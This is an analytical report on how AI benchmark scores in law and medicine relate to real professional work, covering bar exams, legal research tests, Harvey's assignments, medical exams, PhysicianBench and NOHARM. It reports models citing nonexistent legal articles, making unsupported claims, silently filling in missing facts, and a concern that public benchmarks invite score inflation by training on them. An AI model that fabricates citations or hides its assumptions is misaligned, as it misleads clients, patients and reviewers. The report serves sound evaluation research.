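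A future jump in BankerToolBench scores would need careful checking, because the benchmark's tasks and grading criteria are public. Lau and colleagues used the benchmark to train two small models and multiplied their scores by between five and thirteen, from a very low starting point. Developers could do the same with larger models, and the scores might then rise much faster than the models' ability to do other financial work. The private tasks in AA-Briefcase protect better against this.

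SemiAnalysis plans to update GDPx every three to six months, which could produce a usable curve within a couple of years. Readers would need separate results for each field to see an abrupt gain in one field. If a model went from zero to a perfect score in law and improved in no other field, its overall score would rise by only nine points.

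## Law: bar exams, legal benchmarks and legal assignments

Researchers and companies have built tests for each step between a law exam and a finished assignment. Many models have been given more than one of these tests, so the results show how well scores on easier tests predict scores on harder ones. The best models now correctly answer almost 89% of short questions about legal rules and texts, but the best model meets every requirement on 27% of complete assignments of the kind a firm might give a junior lawyer.

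### Exams with a written part

GPT-4's bar exam result is probably the best-known basis for claiming that AI can match lawyers. The Uniform Bar Examination, which many American states use to license lawyers, has multiple-choice questions, essays, and practical tasks such as drafting a letter to a client. Katz and colleagues reported that GPT-4 outscored the average human candidate on the multiple-choice part. Martínez later re-evaluated the result with a different comparison group. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) reports that more cautious conversions of GPT-4's score put it closer to the 40th to 60th percentile of candidates.

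A model's percentile depends on the other candidates as well as the model. Suppose 1,000 people sit an exam and a model beats 700 of them, which puts it at the 70th percentile. If a researcher leaves out the 400 people who failed, the model beats 300 of the remaining 600 with the same answers and falls to the 50th percentile. The lower figure is more useful for comparing the model with people who go on to practise law.

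The gap between choosing an answer and writing one is clearer in other countries' exams. Karp and colleagues describe a study in which models passed the multiple-choice stage of Brazil's bar exam. The second stage requires candidates to draft a court petition, and legal specialists found the models' work incomplete, incoherent or procedurally deficient.

Karp and colleagues ran a similar test. Candidates for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts, take a 50-question multiple-choice test and then have two hours to write a judgment on a case. In 2025, the researchers tested three models under the same time limits. Their software let the models search statutes and past rulings, while the human candidates worked from memory. The official examiners graded the judgments, and the researchers also had GPT-4o grade them using the official criteria and the correct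 legal analysis.

| Model | Multiple choice, earlier exams | Multiple choice, 2025 | Written judgment, examiners' score | Written judgment, GPT-4o's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 88% | 74% | 37 of 100 | 88 of 100 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 85% | 67% of the 30 questions it answered in time | 30 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 77% | 70% | 8 of 100 | 85 of 100 |

All three models failed, because a pass required 50 points and no fundamental errors. The examiners gave each model zero out of 30 for its use of legal provisions. GPT-4.1 raised a problem that wasn't in the case, and Claude cited articles that don't exist. Yet the examiners said some of the judgments looked authentic at first glance.

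These models are more than a year old and wrote about a single case, so their failure is weak evidence of what current models can do. The disagreement between the graders is more relevant today, because most legal benchmarks use a language model as the judge. GPT-4o gave each model 28 of the 30 points for legal provisions and scored the best and worst judgments only five points apart.

### Why an exam can mean less for a model

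Exams for people rely partly on the candidates' earlier training and experience. The Polish exam is open only to people with a law degree who have passed a professional exam and worked in the field for at least five years. Fifty multiple-choice questions can help to choose among them because nearly all have written legal documents and dealt with real disputes, but a model can take the test without that background.

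The correlation between exam scores and practical legal skill among people may not hold among AI models. A person who knows procurement law in detail has often learned it by handling cases, which also teaches them to find the decisive fact and structure an argument. Exam scores and practical skill then rise together, even if the exam doesn't test that skill. A developer can raise a model's exam score by adding legal texts to its training data or letting it search statutes, but neither step necessarily improves its arguments.

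Bielik, a small Polish model, for example, scored only four points below GPT-4.1 on the 2025 multiple-choice test, but the judgment it wrote earned less than a quarter of GPT-4.1's points. Scores on the much larger set of questions from earlier exams did put the three models in the same order as the examiners did. That is slightly encouraging, but establishing a correlation would take results from many more models on both the exam and the work.

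### Short questions and legal research

Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, has tested far more models than the exam studies did. Its *LegalBench* lists results for 151 models on a public collection of short tasks. The tasks include spotting a legal issue, recalling a rule, interpreting a clause, predicting an outcome, explaining how a rule applies, and identifying what an argument is for. One question is about where the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure describe notice requirements. The accepted answer is Rule 4, which covers the first notice of a lawsuit, not Rule 5, which covers later filings.

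GPT-3.5 scores 64.4% on LegalBench, GPT-4 Turbo 80.5%, GPT-5 86.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 87.0%. Claude Fable 5 has the highest score, 88.6%. Scores rose quickly and then flattened. Models may have little left to gain on this benchmark, especially if some of the remaining questions have debatable answers, as the one about notice arguably does.

Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* is harder. Practicing lawyers wrote its questions about US federal and state law, and the model searches case law and the web for up to three hours before it answers. Each question has a list of points that the answer must contain, most often ten. The main score is an all-pass score, the share of 208 private questions on which the answer contains every required point. Vals AI chose this standard because an answer that omits a critical point may still read as sound, which can make it more dangerous than an obviously wrong one.

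| Model | LegalBench | Legal Research Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 87.4% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 88.3% | 54.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.7% | 15.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 86.2% | 46.2% |

Each developer's newer model scores barely higher than its older one on LegalBench but succeeds about two and a half to three times as often on legal research, so a law firm that relied on LegalBench would have concluded that little had changed.

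Scores on the legal research test rose by between 24 and 44 percentage points in all eight areas of law it covers between the two Gemini models, which were released less than a year apart. This fits neither a crashing wave, where gains are fast but narrow, nor a rising tide, where they are broad but slow. A general improvement in searching, or in checking an answer for completeness, could raise scores in every area, though Google's results alone can't show the cause.

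The best score has barely risen since. Claude Opus 5, released in July, scored 55.3%, and the highest score by November 5 was Gemini 4 Carbon's 55.8%. The top five models were within one point of each other. So part of the rapid rise in Google's scores came from catching up with other developers.

A jump on a non-legal test may not carry over to law at all. GPT-6 Astra scored eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, but on Legal Research Bench it scored 39.4% to Sol's 48.1%, a difference of 18 questions. Astra used only a fifth as many tokens, so its lower score may reflect less research rather than worse reasoning. A firm that switched from Sol to Astra because of its score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles could have ended up with worse legal research at the settings tested.

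Models have the most trouble when legal authorities conflict. Across the models tested, 28.4% of all answers passed, but only 20.7% passed on questions that required reconciling several authorities, such as courts that disagree. Every model did worse on these questions than on the rest. Questions about whether a rule is still valid were only slightly harder than average.

GPT-5.4 grades the answers, which raises the problem that Karp and colleagues found, but there is better evidence that this judge works. It agreed with the majority of three human experts 87.4% of the time, while individual experts agreed with the majority 83.4% on average. A short list of specific requirements is probably also easier to apply than broad criteria such as the quality of legal reasoning. But all-pass scores are sensitive to grading errors, because one wrongly rejected point fails the whole answer.

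### Complete assignments

Harvey, a company that sells AI software to law firms, released its Legal Agent Benchmark in May 2026. It has more than 1,200 tasks in 24 areas of law and over 75,000 grading criteria written by experts, about 60 per task. In one task, the model gets a folder of contracts and an internal memo from a planned acquisition, and must find the clauses that could cause trouble if the company changes owners and write a report for the deal's lawyers.

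*Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) scored the leading models under an all-pass standard. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, at 7.1%, and GPT-5.5 scored 2.1%, according to *Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark Results* (Blockchain News, 2026).

The scores have risen since then. OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* reports that GPT-6 Astra met every requirement on 4.6% of Harvey's assignments, GPT-6.2 Astra on 14.6%, and Astra for Law on 16.2%. Astra for Law is GPT-6.2 Astra with legal instructions and a large index of legal sources. OpenAI sells these models, so independent results matter. Two organisations have run their own versions of the test on 120 private assignments from Harvey.

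| Who reported the result | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra | Astra for Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4.6% | 14.6% | 16.2% |
| Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* | 8.6% | 15.0% | 20.8% |
| Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* | 7.1% | 16.3% | not listed |

The independent results confirm that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at these assignments, but not that it is three times as good. Its score is 2.3 times as high in Vals AI's version and 1.7 times as high in Artificial Analysis's. The scores reported for GPT-6.2 Astra are close, so the ratios differ mostly because the scores for GPT-6 Astra do.

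The benefit of the legal configuration is less certain. The score is 1.6 percentage points higher with it in OpenAI's figures and 5.8 points higher in Artificial Analysis's. On 120 assignments, a score of 15% has a standard error of about three points, so even the larger difference could be partly due to chance.

### How much of the rise comes from all-pass scoring

Partial-credit scores on Harvey's test have risen far less. In Artificial Analysis's version, GPT-6 Astra met 90.6% of the criteria and GPT-6.2 Astra met 93.8%, so the share of missed criteria fell by about a third.

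If errors were independent, a model that meets 93.8% of about 60 criteria would complete only about 2% of assignments. The actual 15% means that errors cluster. A simple formula with a smaller number of independent requirements fits the results surprisingly well:

all-pass score ≈ q^28

Here q is the partial-credit score. The exponent of 28 is a rough fit to the results in the table below, which come from two versions of the test and include the July results in Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026). Scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable, but the relation between partial credit and all-pass is similar in both.

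| Model and version | Criteria met | All-pass score | Score from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, July | 90.1% | 5.0% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, July | 91.1% | 7.5% | 7% |
| Claude Fable 5, July | 93.6% | 14.2% | 16% |
| GPT-6 Astra, November | 90.6% | 8.6% | 6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 93.8% | 15.0% | 17% |
| Astra for Law, November | 94.4% | 20.8% | 20% |

According to the formula, the gain of 3.2 points in criteria met should have raised OpenAI's all-pass score from about 6% to 17%. The observed rise was from 8.6% to 15.0%. All-pass scoring is therefore enough to explain why a small improvement looks large, without supposing that GPT-6.2 Astra crossed a threshold in legal ability.

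The formula also explains why so many models score zero. A model that meets 80% of the criteria would complete about one assignment in 500. In July, 13 of the 28 models that Artificial Analysis tested completed none, although most models met a majority of the criteria. Most of the rise in the all-pass score is still to come. By the formula, the score would rise from 20% to 80% as the share of criteria met increases from 94.4% to 99.2%.

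The same effect is weaker on Legal Research Bench, where answers have fewer requirements. OpenAI reports that in Vals AI's evaluation of November 16, Astra for Law earned full credit on 53.8% of questions and 90.9% of the available points. If each question had ten independent requirements of equal weight, earning 90.9% of the points would mean full credit on about 39% of questions. The higher actual figure suggests that errors cluster in certain answers here too, although questions with few requirements also raise the share that earn full credit.

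Astra for Law's full-credit rate was about 46% in September. If its errors clustered in the same way then, it was earning about 89% of the points, so an eight-point rise in full credit required only about two more points of partial credit. The 89% and two-point figures are estimates because OpenAI gives no partial-credit score for September.

### Invented citations and unsupported claims

A checklist of legal requirements can miss serious errors, because a report can contain everything the graders asked for and still include a false statement.

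Early studies found that AI systems often hallucinated, or made up information, when answering legal questions. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Dahl and colleagues that asked public chatbots about federal court cases. Hallucination rates ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. Legal research tools that look up sources before answering did better. Karp and colleagues cite a study of LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters products that found rates of 17% to 33%.

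More recent comparisons leave out some of the most widely used products. In October 2025, Vals AI compared three specialised legal research tools and ChatGPT with lawyers from a US firm who worked without generative AI, and found that the AI systems were more accurate. But Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) notes that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part, and that vLex withdrew before publication. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) also notes the absence of key vendors. When companies can choose whether to appear, the published results may favour the better products.

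The best current figures come from Harvey's test. Artificial Analysis now checks each document for claims that the source files don't support, and gives no credit for an assignment with an error that would mislead a reader on an important point. GPT-6 Astra and Astra for Law made 0.03 such errors per assignment, or about four across all 120 assignments. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 made 1.68 per assignment, or about 200 in total.

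These rates don't form a trend with the earlier ones because the older studies asked about case law, where a model can invent a court decision, while Artificial Analysis checks a document against files the model already has. A model that rarely misstates a contract may still invent a precedent. According to Lou and Shin, invented material was still appearing in prominent law firms' court filings in April 2026.

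The check for unsupported claims changes which models look best:

| Model | Vals AI, all-pass | Artificial Analysis, all-pass | Misleading errors per assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder Full | 23.3% | 13.1% | 0.62 |
| Qwen4 Max | 21.3% | 9.4% | 0.36 |
| Grok 4.7 | 18.3% | 9.4% | 0.74 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16.3% | 15.0% | 0.06 |

GPT-6.2 Astra ranks twelfth in Vals AI's version, which doesn't apply this penalty, and second in Artificial Analysis's version, behind Astra for Law. The two versions also use different harnesses and judges, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference. But the three models that lose about half their score are the ones that make many unsupported claims.

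For OpenAI's models, missing content is now a much bigger problem than invented content. GPT-6.2 Astra makes a misleading error in at most about 6% of assignments but fails 85% of them, so nearly all its failures come from unmet criteria. A firm reviewing this model's work should spend most of its effort looking for omissions, which is harder than checking what the model wrote.

### Facts that a lawyer has already prepared

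Lou and Shin argue that legal benchmarks test legal reasoning but not lawyering, by which they mean turning a client's account into a legal question. This requires picking out the relevant facts and working out where the case stands procedurally. In a benchmark question, an expert has already done this work, so the scores show how well a model does with a prepared question, not how well it does for someone who has no lawyer.

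In US state courts, about three quarters of the roughly 20 million civil cases filed each year involve at least one party without a lawyer. Lou and Shin cite a survey of federal judges and court clerks, who reported that litigants without lawyers often leave out important information or bury it in a long narrative.

A sample question from Legal Research Bench concerns a trucking company that leases two refrigerated trailers through a financing company. The trailers break down, the manufacturer goes bankrupt, and the trucking company wants to know whether it can stop paying. The answer depends partly on a detail included in the question, which is that the trucking company received a copy of the trailers' purchase contract before signing the lease. Under Virginia law, this helps make the agreement a "finance lease", so the company has to keep paying. A business owner describing the problem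 might never mention the paperwork, so a good lawyer would ask about it.

Models often don't ask for information they lack. Lou and Shin cite research in which models filled in missing details without saying so and answered anyway 41.1% of the time. They also cite a 2025 study in which training models to reason made them 24% worse, on average, at declining to answer when they lacked information. They therefore suggest that legal AI could improve for lawyers while improving less, or getting worse, for people without a lawyer. This is possible, but the evidence comes from general tests of earlier models, and newer training methods may have changed the result.

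Lou and Shin also ran a small experiment of their own, adding typing errors or irrelevant sentences about scenery to 100 multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a benchmark based on law school exams. The accuracy of three small OpenAI models generally fell, and their ranking changed. But the experiment put a typing error in every second, third or fourth word, far more than most people make, and the sentences about scenery were unlike the irrelevant details in a real dispute. Lou and Shin call the exercise a primer and don't draw firm conclusions from it.

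The argument applies less to Harvey's test, where a model has to find the important clauses in a folder of contracts, though those instructions also name the legal issue to look for. Lou and Shin accept that benchmarks can be a reasonable guide when a lawyer supplies the facts and reviews the answer. To test how well models serve people without a lawyer, researchers could have people with no legal training describe a set of disputes in their own words, let the models ask questions, and compare the models' answers with the ones they give when a lawyer describes the same facts.

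### Which forecasts the scores support

Legal benchmarks are most useful for a rough ranking of models. In Vals AI's published results, the rank correlation between LegalBench and Legal Research Bench is about 0.60 across the 58 models that appear in both. The correlation between Legal Research Bench and Vals AI's version of Harvey's test is about 0.66 across 35 models. The correlation between LegalBench and Harvey's test is higher, at about 0.81, but much less certain because only 11 models appear in both.

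Correlations like these can separate strong models from weak ones, but they can't distinguish between strong models. The top 12 of the 58 models on LegalBench score within about two points of each other on that benchmark, but their scores on legal research range from 18% to 55%. Even a test closer to legal work doesn't always show which model is better at it. Claude Opus 5.5 beats Muse Spark Open on legal research by 50.5% to 38.5%, but loses to it on Harvey's assignments by 9.2% to 25.0%.

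General measures of capability can also mislead buyers. Claude Fable 5.2 overtook GPT-6 Astra on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November, but scored lower than Astra in both independent versions of Harvey's test. A firm choosing between leading models would do better to test them on its own past assignments.

The scores can't predict how often a model will get real legal work right, because the success rate depends too much on the task and the standard. Workers in the MIT study accepted about half of the answers to short legal tasks, the best model fully completes 27% of Harvey's assignments, and according to one report, every model scored zero on the law tasks in GDPx. Even on Harvey's assignments, Qwen4 Max scores 21% or 9% depending on who runs the test. A firm could use these figures as a warning that complete, error-free work is still uncommon, but not as an estimate of its own error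 rate.

Forecasting a date is harder still, because the curves are short and the tests keep changing. By the formula for Harvey's test, a model would have to meet about 97.6% of the criteria to complete half the assignments. OpenAI's models cut their share of missed criteria by a third in about two months. If they kept up that pace, they would reach that level in the spring of 2027. But in Artificial Analysis's version of the test, the highest partial-credit score among the leading models is 96.0%, from a Meta model released in September. No model released since has beaten it, so extending that trend would not give a date.

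## Medicine: licensing exams, clinical cases and patient records

Medical benchmarks cover a similar range to legal ones, from exam questions to tasks inside a patient's record. The leading models score at least 85% on several tests of medical knowledge. The best model completes 62% of a set of clinical tasks that require finding information in a record, acting on it and documenting the result. The best score on a set of administrative cases is about 25%.

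Most of the current results come from *InclusionMed* (2026), which compares 22 models on the same five benchmarks. Earlier comparisons between medical tests often had only a few models in common.

### Exam questions

MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions published in 2021, became a standard measure of medical AI. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that models had reached expert level on licensing exams by 2023. By late 2025, *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) described traditional tests of medical knowledge as saturated.

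Some other knowledge tests have reached the same point. *InclusionMed* tried eight shortlisted benchmarks on eight models and dropped three knowledge tests because the top three models each scored at least 85%. The five benchmarks in its final set mainly test reasoning or practical work rather than knowledge.

Harder questions can still distinguish between models. Luo and colleagues combined MedQA with two other multiple-choice collections, chose 100 questions on each of 11 topics, and gave them to 71 models. GPT-5, the strongest model, answered 65.8% of the hardest group correctly. Harder questions keep an exam useful for longer, but the model still only has to pick from the options given.

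A high exam score also doesn't show that a model used the evidence a physician would use. Wu and colleagues cite studies in which models scored well on licensing-exam questions with images even when researchers withheld the images. The text may have contained enough information to answer, or the wording may have given the answer away. Either way, the score isn't evidence that the model can read an X-ray.

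Researchers can check for this kind of weakness by changing details that shouldn't affect the answer. Wu and colleagues did this with clinical cases in a later version of their study. For each case, specialists chose ten changes that left the correct advice the same, such as an addition to the patient's medical history. Clinical tools that look up medical sources handled the changes better than general-purpose models did. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 56 medical benchmarks in *Beyond the Leaderboard* and found only three with a clear test of robustness.

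As in law, an exam score may mean less for a model than for a person, because physicians also need years of supervised work with patients before they can practise.

### Conversations and clinicians' questions

HealthBench replaces multiple-choice questions with open-ended conversations about health. *InclusionMed* leaves it out too, because the eight models' scores were so close that their standard deviation was at most four points. Yet two of those models, GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.3, average 36.1 and 8.9 on tests of practical work. A benchmark can evidently stop distinguishing between models before they have mastered it.

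HealthBench Professional does separate them. It has 525 cases in which a clinician asks for help and the model writes the next reply. Physicians wrote the grading criteria for each case, and GPT-5.4 applies them. The final score is adjusted for length.

The ten highest-ranked models in *InclusionMed* did best on patient communication, with a median score of 69.1. Their median was 55.5 on clinical decisions and 47.0 on medical calculations. All ten scored lower on planning and carrying out treatment than on assessment and diagnosis. Models with similar scores on medical understanding could differ greatly on safety and ethics. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 59.5 on understanding and 21.0 on safety and ethics, while Astra scored 63.7 and 62.5.

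This result for communication is the opposite of what the exam questions suggested in Luo and colleagues' study, where communication was among the weakest topics. The newer models may have improved, but choosing the best description of a conversation is also a different task from writing a good reply. Neither result is very precise, because only 31 of Luo and colleagues' communication questions passed their check that the questions on a topic measure one ability, and the five *InclusionMed* benchmarks have only 32 communication tasks in total.

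Models did worst on criteria that required them to gather or clarify information, a skill that exam questions rarely test. The median model met 66.1% of these criteria, weighted by importance, and seven of the ten models scored lowest on this type.

### Work inside a patient's record

PhysicianBench requires a model to act on its decisions in a simulated electronic health record. In each of its 100 cases, which cover 21 specialties, the model has to find the relevant information, decide what to do, take actions such as entering an order, and document the work. A case counts as a success only if the model passes every checkpoint, and cases have 6.7 checkpoints on average.

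*InclusionMed* reports enough detail to compare this all-pass score with a partial-credit score. The last column shows the expected all-pass score if errors were independent and every case had the average number of checkpoints.

| Model | Checkpoints passed | Cases fully passed | Expected with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 90.7% | 62% | 52% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 89.9% | 59% | 49% |
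| GPT-6 Astra | 86.9% | 46% | 39% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 80.3% | 41% | 23% |
| Kimi K3 | 80.3% | 33% | 23% |

Errors cluster within cases here, as they do within Harvey's legal assignments. The two Kimi models failed the same number of checkpoints, 132 out of 670, but K3.1 Pro completed eight more cases because its errors were concentrated in fewer of them. That difference could be partly chance, since each model attempted each case only once.

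On Harvey's legal test, which has about 60 criteria per assignment, GPT-6 Astra met 90.6% of the criteria but completed 8.6% of the assignments. Fable 5.1 passed almost the same share of the medical checkpoints and completed 62% of the cases. Much of the apparent gap between law and medicine therefore comes from the number of requirements per task.

The top ten models together failed 7% of checkpoints for retrieving data, 13% for clinical reasoning, and 18% each for taking actions and documenting care. Almost half of all failures were outside clinical reasoning, the only one of these four skills that a written exam comes close to testing. A hospital might reduce some of these failures with better software for placing orders or writing notes, even if the model's medical reasoning stayed the same.

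*InclusionMed* also reports that eight of the ten models did worse on treatment than on diagnosis in PhysicianBench. This only weakly supports the similar result on HealthBench Professional, because the percentages imply that only seven PhysicianBench cases were about diagnosis.

Administrative work is harder still for current models. CHI-Bench has 75 cases from US healthcare operations, such as requesting an insurer's approval before treatment or reviewing such a request for the insurer. The model has to follow a handbook, use the software provided and produce the required records. CHI-Bench also uses an all-pass rule. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 share the highest success rate, 25.3%, and GPT-6 Luna has the lowest, 4.4%.

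### Advice that leaves something out

A recommendation can be correct but still harm a patient by omitting an urgent test. Wu and colleagues built the NOHARM benchmark to measure this. Its cases come from real consultations in which a primary-care physician wrote to a specialist for advice. For the first version, from December 2025, they tested 31 models on 100 cases in ten specialties.

The researchers listed possible actions for each case, 4,249 in all. Three physicians independently rated each action on a nine-point scale that combined its appropriateness with the severity of the harm from a wrong decision. Failing to recommend an appropriate action is an error of omission, and recommending an inappropriate one is an error of commission. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it that way.

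One case involves a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma who had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab. She wants to continue, and her next dose is due in two weeks. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the dose, contacting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested going ahead more slowly, with drugs to reduce the reaction. Stopping is the safer course, although Gemini's answer sounds careful and takes her wishes into account. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall safety score in the first version of the study.

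In that version, the best model made at least one severe error in about 9% of cases and the worst in about 22%. Omissions accounted for 76.6% of severe errors. As a baseline, the researchers scored a policy of giving every patient reassurance and nothing else, which caused severe harm in about 29% of cases. Every model made severe errors in a smaller share of cases than that. But a model can make several severe errors in one case, and the two models with the most made about 40 across the 100 cases, compared with 29 for the baseline.

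#### How safety relates to exam scores

Wu and colleagues compared three NOHARM measures with scores on MedQA and four general benchmarks. Safety is an index of all harmful errors, weighted by severity. Completeness is the share of cases in which the model recommended every highly appropriate action. Restraint measures how well a model avoids recommending care of doubtful benefit.

| NOHARM measure | Range across models | Benchmarks with a significant correlation |
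|---|---|---|
| Safety | 46% to 70% | GPQA-Diamond (0.61), LMArena (0.64) |
| Completeness | 28% to 67% | None |
| Restraint | 45% to 69% | MedQA (0.51) |

Safety correlated with a test of graduate-level science and with people's general preferences among chatbots, but not significantly with the medical exam. The strongest of these correlations accounted for only about 41% of the variation between models.

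Medical knowledge may still matter for safety despite these figures. If most models score near the top of MedQA, small differences in their scores are partly noise, which weakens any correlation. A single benchmark also couldn't closely track both completeness and restraint, because models that recommend more of the necessary actions tend to recommend more doubtful ones too. Across 177 models and combinations of models, the correlation between completeness and restraint was −0.69.

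The relationship may also have changed. A 2026 revision expanded the benchmark to 1,100 tasks by adding the altered versions of each case, adopted a different main score, and tested newer models. According to its summary, safety correlates with scores on both general and medical benchmarks. The 2025 correlations are therefore better evidence about models from that period than about current ones.

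Omissions remained a problem in the revision. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) reports potential for severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, with omissions accounting for more than 80% of severe errors. The revised main score adds credit for covering the appropriate actions and deducts it for recommending wrong ones. It weights mild, moderate and severe items at 1, 8 and 24, so missing one critical test lowers the score as much as missing 24 minor steps.

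#### How serious the omissions are

Some of these omissions matter less than one would expect from the figures. Wu and colleagues found their automated grader very strict, because it often counted an action as missing if the model's answer implied it without stating it. Many of the missing items were patient advice or follow-up plans, which a model or a physician may not have treated as part of the request. An experienced physician might supply these items without help, but someone who treats the answer as a complete plan would leave them out.

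*IatroBench* (2026), a preregistered study, also found that omissions were the larger problem. Across six models, average harm scores ranged from 0.79 to 2.28 for omission and did not exceed 0.61 for commission. Claude Opus had the lowest omission score, but a version of Opus did the grading, so an independent grader would make that ranking more convincing.

The two studies produced very different results for at least one model. Llama 4 Maverick had the worst omission score in *IatroBench*, but in the first version of NOHARM it was among the five models least likely to make a severe error in a case. The studies used different cases and scoring rules, so both results may be right. If a hospital relied on only one study, its impression of the model would depend heavily on which one it chose.

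### Comparisons with physicians

An error rate is hard to interpret without knowing how physicians would do on the same cases. Wu and colleagues had ten board-certified internists answer 30 of the NOHARM cases; they could use the internet and medical references but not AI. On safety, the best model scored 9.7 percentage points higher than the physicians, and the weakest models scored 19.2 points lower. The average model scored 15.6 points higher than the physicians on completeness and about the same on restraint.

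The omissions that make the models look dangerous were even more common in the physicians' answers, which is a strong reason not to judge a model against perfection. A model with a 9% rate of severe errors might still improve care if the alternative is a generalist's unaided answer or a long wait for a specialist.

The comparison favours the models in some ways. The physicians were generalists answering questions that other generalists had found difficult enough to send to a specialist. The comparison also uses the best of 31 models rather than a typical one. Physicians may leave out routine follow-up when writing for a study, whereas a model can easily list every step. Ten physicians are also too few to represent the profession.

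The cases also omit much of a consultation. A primary-care physician had already examined the patient, chosen the important facts and written a question. Specialists usually look through the patient's chart as well, but a model in NOHARM answers once, from text. The researchers added missing details to some cases so that the answers could be judged, which probably made the task easier for both physicians and models. Most of the cases were puzzling outpatient problems rather than emergencies or routine visits.

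Wu and colleagues also cite studies in which models outperformed people on diagnostic and management reasoning, and they describe earlier tests of complex diagnostic cases as saturated. The private diagnostic test in *InclusionMed* suggests that such results depend heavily on how success is defined. It uses 312 cases adapted from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s reports from Massachusetts General Hospital, and a model gets credit only if its main diagnosis is correct and it makes no unsupported additional diagnosis. The published averages imply that the leading models meet this standard in roughly half the cases.

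That score may overstate diagnostic ability because models may have seen the published reports, including the answers, during training. Each case also comes with a history, examination findings and test results, so the model doesn't have to decide which questions to ask or which tests to order. A model could do well on these cases and still miss a common illness because it never asked about a symptom. However, the journal's cases are unusually difficult, so the score may instead understate diagnostic ability.

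### Whether the rankings agree

Luo and colleagues offer the broadest evidence on whether exam scores identify the better model. They compared the ranking of models on their exam questions with rankings on other medical tests, using a statistic called Kendall's tau. Tau is 1 if every pair of models is in the same order on both tests, 0 if half the pairs are, and −1 if none are. The last column converts tau into the approximate share of pairs in the same order, ignoring ties.

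| Other test | Models in common | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's preferences on medical questions | 36 | 0.57 | 78% |
| Expert preferences on medical questions | 21 | 0.44 | 72% |
| MedHELM | 6 | 0.73 | 87% |
| HealthBench conversations | 8 | 0.55 | 77% |
| Medical safety | 14 | 0.51 | 75% |
| Open-ended clinical questions | 12 | 0.46 | 73% |
| Writing clinical notes | 14 | 0.34 | 67% |
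| Summarising notes | 14 | −0.30 | 35% |

For the first six tests, someone who chose between two models by exam score would pick the better one about three times in four, which corresponds to a tau of about 0.5. That is typically equivalent to about 0.7 on the scale used for the legal tests' rank correlations, so exams seem to be about as informative in medicine as in law.

The results for notes are less encouraging, although neither correlation is statistically significant. Writing and summarising notes depend heavily on including what is in the source and adding nothing else, which requires little of the medical knowledge that exams test. The result for MedHELM is also uncertain, because only six models had scores on both tests, but its breadth still makes it a useful comparison. Stanford HAI's *Holistic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Medical Applications* describes 31 datasets,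 11 of them new, that include patient notes, codes from health records, and conversations between patients and clinicians.

Scoring the exam with better statistics does little to improve its predictions. Luo and colleagues also ranked the models by ability scores from item response theory instead of accuracy. The new ranking agreed slightly better with four of the first six tests and equally well with the other two. The median gain in tau was 0.026, and none of the improvements was statistically significant. This suggests that the exam's predictions are limited mainly by what its questions cover, rather than by how researchers score the answers.

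The models in that study ranged from three billion parameters to more than 400 billion, and such a wide range makes rankings on different tests more likely to agree. *InclusionMed* is a harder test because most of its 22 models are recent. It divides its benchmarks into reasoning (clinicians' questions and diagnosis) and agency (practical tasks such as working in a patient's record). In its published scores, the rank correlation between the two groups is about 0.65. The correlation between scores on work for healthcare professionals and on administrative work is only about 0.43.

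Among the ten highest-ranked models, the correlation between reasoning and PhysicianBench scores is only about 0.12. GPT-6 Astra ranks first in reasoning but seventh of the ten on PhysicianBench. The low correlation understates how closely the two abilities are related, because a model weak in one could reach the top ten only by being strong in the other. But it still matters in practice, because a hospital would probably choose among models like these.

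The choice of grader could contribute to the disagreement. OpenAI models grade both reasoning benchmarks, and the top two models in reasoning are also from OpenAI. PhysicianBench relies partly on software that checks the state of the patient's record, so a grader's preferences can affect its scores less. When Wu and colleagues tried several graders on NOHARM, Claude and Gemini also rated OpenAI's models most highly, which is some evidence against favouritism. Nobody has published the same check for the two reasoning benchmarks in *InclusionMed*, though it would only require regrading the existing answers with another company's model.

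### Which forecasts the scores support

The medical evidence supports a rough forecast of which model is better, especially when one is much stronger overall, but all of it compares one test with another. Chen and colleagues reviewed 56 benchmarks for evidence of a link between scores and performance in real clinical work. Of these, 45% didn't address the question, roughly half discussed it only in theory, and one offered a preliminary analysis of data.

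The review judged benchmarks by their public documentation up to July 2025 and gave no credit for anything the documents left out, so it may have missed unpublished work. It also predates PhysicianBench and NOHARM, which measure performance on more realistic tasks but do not compare scores with patient outcomes. Chen and colleagues also cite a study by Alaa and colleagues that found benchmark results correlated poorly with performance in real clinical settings.

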